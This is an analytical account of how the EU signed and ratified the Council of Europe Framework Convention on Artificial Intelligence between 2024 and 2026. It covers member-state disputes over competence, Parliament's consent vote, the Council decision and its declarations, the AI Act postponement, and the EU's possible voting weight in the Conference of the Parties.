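Portugal's objection to the text had some merit. The Court's 2014 judgment on broadcasters' rights is also harder to apply to national security than to most other gaps between the Convention and the AI Act. EU legislators chose the limits on retransmission rights, whereas the EU excluded national security from the AI Act because the member states had never given it responsibility for the subject. A treaty duty on national security would not change the scope of an EU rule in the same way, although the Commission can still answer that the Convention creates no new duty there.

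The remedy that follows from Portugal's argument is less clear. Portugal described national security as the exclusive responsibility of the member states, yet it called the matters at stake shared competence. If competence is shared, the Council can still let the EU join alone. Portugal did not ask to sign the Convention itself. It said that 27 votes for the EU were of the greatest importance and promised to apply the Convention in the light of EU law.

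In its statement, France did not dispute exclusive competence but wanted the Commission to follow both steps of recital 6. If the EU failed to obtain 27 votes, France expected the Commission to propose empowering the member states. If the Commission did not, France would consider that nobody was properly defending the EU's general interest and would examine "all appropriate steps forward", which it did not specify. France also wanted the Commission to keep governments fully informed about the Conference, give them enough time to negotiate common positions, and present the Council's position faithfully.

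The Commission read the same recital differently. It promised to "strive" for 27 votes, but said that if it failed it would consider "other appropriate courses of action" in the EU's best interest. It did not commit to proposing that member states join, and it added that nothing in the decision should interfere with its right to decide what to propose. Case C-24/20 supports the Commission on that last point. Its position nevertheless made the assurance the governments had negotiated in July politically uncertain again. The French statement reads like an attempt to hold the Commission to that assurance.

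The Council entered all three statements in its minutes. They have little legal force, since the Court does not use such statements to interpret an EU act unless the act's wording reflects them. France and the other governments had a more practical means of pressure because the decision of 28 August authorised only the signature, and the Commission would have to return to the Council for approval before the EU could ratify.

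## From the Vilnius signature to EU ratification, September 2024 to December 2026

On 5 September 2024, eight days after the Council's vote, Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová signed the Convention for the EU at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Seven members of the Council of Europe signed the same day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom. Israel and the United States also signed. Lithuania, the host, did not sign, nor did any other EU member state. The Commission later counted Montenegro among that day's signatories, but it signed on 5 November, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

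The Commission presented the treaty as an extension of its own law. "Europe's AI Act is going global", its president, Ursula von der Leyen, wrote on X (quoted in Leblanc, *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*). Her claim overstated what the other signatories had taken on, since the Convention has none of the Act's detailed duties for suppliers and lets each party choose how to deal with companies. But it suited the Commission's legal case, because a treaty that only extended the AI Act abroad would look like a matter for the EU alone.

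*The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), was a little more careful. It called the treaty "fully in line" with the AI Act and mentioned the treaty's flexibility over companies. But it wrongly said that private actors could adopt alternative measures, a choice that belongs to the parties to the treaty.

### The proposal to conclude the Convention

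On 3 June 2025, nine months after the signature, the Commission proposed in COM(2025) 265 that the EU conclude the Convention as an "EU only" agreement, on the terms of the 2024 decision. The Council would again decide by qualified majority, but this time the European Parliament also had to consent, because the Convention covers a field in which Parliament and the Council normally legislate together.

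The Commission had little to gain from reopening the compromise of August 2024, and it copied the Council's recitals on competence, national security and the 27 votes into its own draft. In the accompanying memorandum, the Commission went slightly further and wrote that it "will propose" empowering the member states to join if the EU failed to obtain 27 votes. The recital uses only "should", and in August 2024 the Commission had reserved the right to consider other courses of action. The memorandum is not binding, and the stronger verb may only be a loose paraphrase, since the sentence is presented as a description of the recitals. Still, a government that wanted to hold the Commission to the fallback could now quote the memorandum.

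According to the memorandum, members of the Council of Europe will fund the Conference of the Parties through the organisation's ordinary budget, while non-member parties, including the EU, will each pay a separate contribution agreed with the Committee of Ministers. The EU's 27 member states will therefore help to fund a body in which they have no seats of their own.

By 22 July the Council had a draft ready for Parliament, and its recitals did not change again. The next day the secretariat opened a written vote on whether to request Parliament's consent. In its notice, the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the decision to request the consent* (2025), the secretariat gave governments until noon on 28 July to answer and invited them to include any statements. Apparently none sent a statement. The request went to Parliament on 29 July.

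### Parliament's consent

Parliament can only accept or reject a treaty put to it for consent. An MEP who supported the Convention but wanted the member states to join as well could not amend the Council's draft.

The European Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties handled the file jointly and backed the Convention on 27 January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions. Their report, *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), argued that joining would anchor the AI Act in an internationally recognised framework. It described the Convention as an international baseline and EU law as the higher and more detailed standard, and noted that the Convention, unlike the Act, does not explicitly require human oversight. The report does not discuss whether the EU should join alone or how many votes it should have. The legal affairs committee, which could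 have examined the question of competence, had decided in July 2025 not to give an opinion.

The full Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The vote divided along party lines, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) on HowTheyVote.eu, a website that compiles MEPs' recorded votes. Every member who took part from the centre-right European People's Party, the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens voted in favour, as did all but one member of the Left. Most of the votes against came from two far-right groups, Patriots for Europe (56) and Europe of Sovereign Nations (25). Most of the European Conservatives and Reformists abstained.

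None of the opponents seems to have published an explanation of their vote. Some may have objected to the EU joining in place of its member states, but they could just as easily have opposed AI regulation in general, so the result is poor evidence of what MEPs thought about competence.

In the European Parliament's resolution, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026), MEPs consented to "the conclusion of the Convention". The EU had signed the convention eighteen months earlier, a step that did not require Parliament's consent. Several reports of the vote wrongly said that Parliament had approved the EU's "signature", repeating a mistake in the headline of Parliament's own press release, *Parliament backs EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

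### The Council's decision and ratification

The member states' deputy ambassadors approved the decision on 15 April 2026, and ministers adopted it in Luxembourg on 21 April without discussion. The Council of the EU's agenda (2026) listed it between a research agreement with Lebanon and planned talks with Japan.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) repeats the 2024 recitals on competence and votes almost word for word. Its list of supporting EU laws still includes the 1985 directive on defective products, although the EU had adopted a replacement in October 2024.

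The operative articles changed. In 2024 the Council had instructed the Commission to ensure the signing, and the Commission had objected. The 2026 decision contains no such instruction about depositing the ratification, so the institutions avoided repeating that argument. The Council also added an article on how the EU will implement the Convention and attached two declarations.

The agenda lists no government statements with the decision, so Portugal apparently did not repeat its 2024 objection to exclusive competence, and France apparently did not repeat its demand that the Commission follow the fallback. Neither had necessarily changed its position, since both had already put their views on record and the recital that France relied on was still in the text.

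Before the EU concluded the Convention, any member government could also have asked the Court of Justice under Article 218(11) TFEU whether the EU had the power to join alone, much as Parliament had asked about the Istanbul Convention. Once the Council's decision was published, governments had a little over two months to seek its annulment. No government seems to have done either, so the Court has not ruled on the competence claim.

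Disagreement over the EU's role in Strasbourg continued over a draft Council of Europe recommendation on equality and AI. The Council of the EU adopted an EU position on the draft in November 2025, which Hungary opposed. In *Statement by Hungary* (Council of the EU, 2025), it disputed that the recommendation could have legal effects and therefore that the Council needed to adopt a formal EU position under Article 218(9) TFEU. The same dispute could arise in the Conference of the Parties, which will also issue recommendations. Hungary would have less room to act independently there, because it has its own seat in the Committee of Ministers but would have none in the Conference.

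The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, during a session of the Committee of Ministers. Ratification came twenty months after signature, compared with six years for the Istanbul Convention.

### How the EU will apply the Convention

The Convention will bind the member states even though they are not parties, because Article 216(2) TFEU makes treaties concluded by the EU binding on its institutions and member states. A national ministry that uses AI will have to comply with the Convention under EU law, but the EU will be responsible to the other parties for the ministry's conduct.

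Under Article 3 of the 2026 decision, the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, "where applicable". This seems intended to keep governments from passing 27 separate implementing laws. The approach suits the Convention's rules on transparency or risk assessment well enough, but it is harder to apply to judicial independence or to remedies against public authorities, which depend largely on national law. If EU law leaves a gap there, the EU will have to legislate, where it has the power, or point to national rules that Article 3 does not mention.

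In the first of the two declarations, the EU says it will use the AI Act to apply the Convention's full principles and obligations to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. This is the stricter of the two options the Convention offers. Norway chose the same option when it signed, in a one-sentence declaration that names no domestic law. Ukraine chose the looser option, "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database records no declaration on the subject from any other signatory, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which can still make one when they ratify.

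The declaration does not obviously cover a company that builds an AI system but has not yet released or used it, although the Convention's research exemption will apply to many such cases.

The second declaration applies the Convention to the territories where the EU treaties apply, "with regard to the competence of the Union". If the EU has exclusive competence over the whole Convention, those words add nothing. They are probably standard drafting, but another party could ask whether they limit how the Convention applies.

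The EU chose the AI Act as its main instrument, which also tied its compliance to the Act's timetable, and this was changing as the EU ratified. Negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, and Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The duties, which were due to apply in stages from August 2026, will now apply from December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Parliament's committees had adopted the same dates in their March position, according to the European Outdoor Group (2026), a trade body.

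The postponement affects the part of the Act that matters most for the Convention. It delays the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some public bodies and providers of public services must carry out before using a high-risk system. Parliament's report had called this assessment a "particularly important bridge" between the two texts. The EU is not in breach, because the Convention is not yet in force, and in the meantime the Act's bans on certain practices and the General Data Protection Regulation apply.

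### Signatories and entry into force

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's. The signatories are the EU, fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026. The Council of Europe's website lists the EU as the only party, but the treaty's obligations do not yet apply to it.

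The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three. By joining without its 27 member states, the EU avoided waiting for national parliaments, but the three ratifications must then come from the Council's other 19 members. Of those 19, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have signed.

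The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the four missing ratifications all came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The EU would then be bound by the Convention for eight months before the AI Act's high-risk duties began to apply. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining, so the EU's first report could still describe those duties as applying, at least to the first group of systems.

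### What 27 votes would mean

How much the number of votes matters depends on how many others join. The table assumes that the EU joins without its member states and that every other party has one vote.

| Parties | EU with one vote | EU with 27 votes |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum of five | 1 of 5 (20 per cent) | 27 of 31 (87 per cent) |
| All 21 current signatories | 1 of 21 (5 per cent) | 27 of 47 (57 per cent) |
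| The EU and all 30 non-EU states that helped to draft the treaty | 1 of 31 (3 per cent) | 27 of 57 (47 per cent) |

If all the current signatories joined and the EU had 27 votes, it could win any simple majority vote by itself. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need five of the other twenty parties to vote with it, and those twenty could adopt nothing without it. If the EU had only one vote, it would have the same weight as any other party, including San Marino.

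The first row may be the most relevant, because the Conference must settle its rules in its first year, when there may be few parties. The EU would have fewer governments to persuade, but they would be agreeing to a body in which the EU had several times their combined votes. They might accept this if the Conference made its important decisions by consensus, since the number of votes would then hardly matter.

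The EU can also point out that the fallback leads to a similar result. If all 27 member states joined and the EU had no extra vote, they would again hold 27 of 47 votes. Other parties that refused would only delay this result until the national ratifications were complete.

There is no public sign yet of talks on the rules of procedure, or of a Commission proposal for the EU's position on them.
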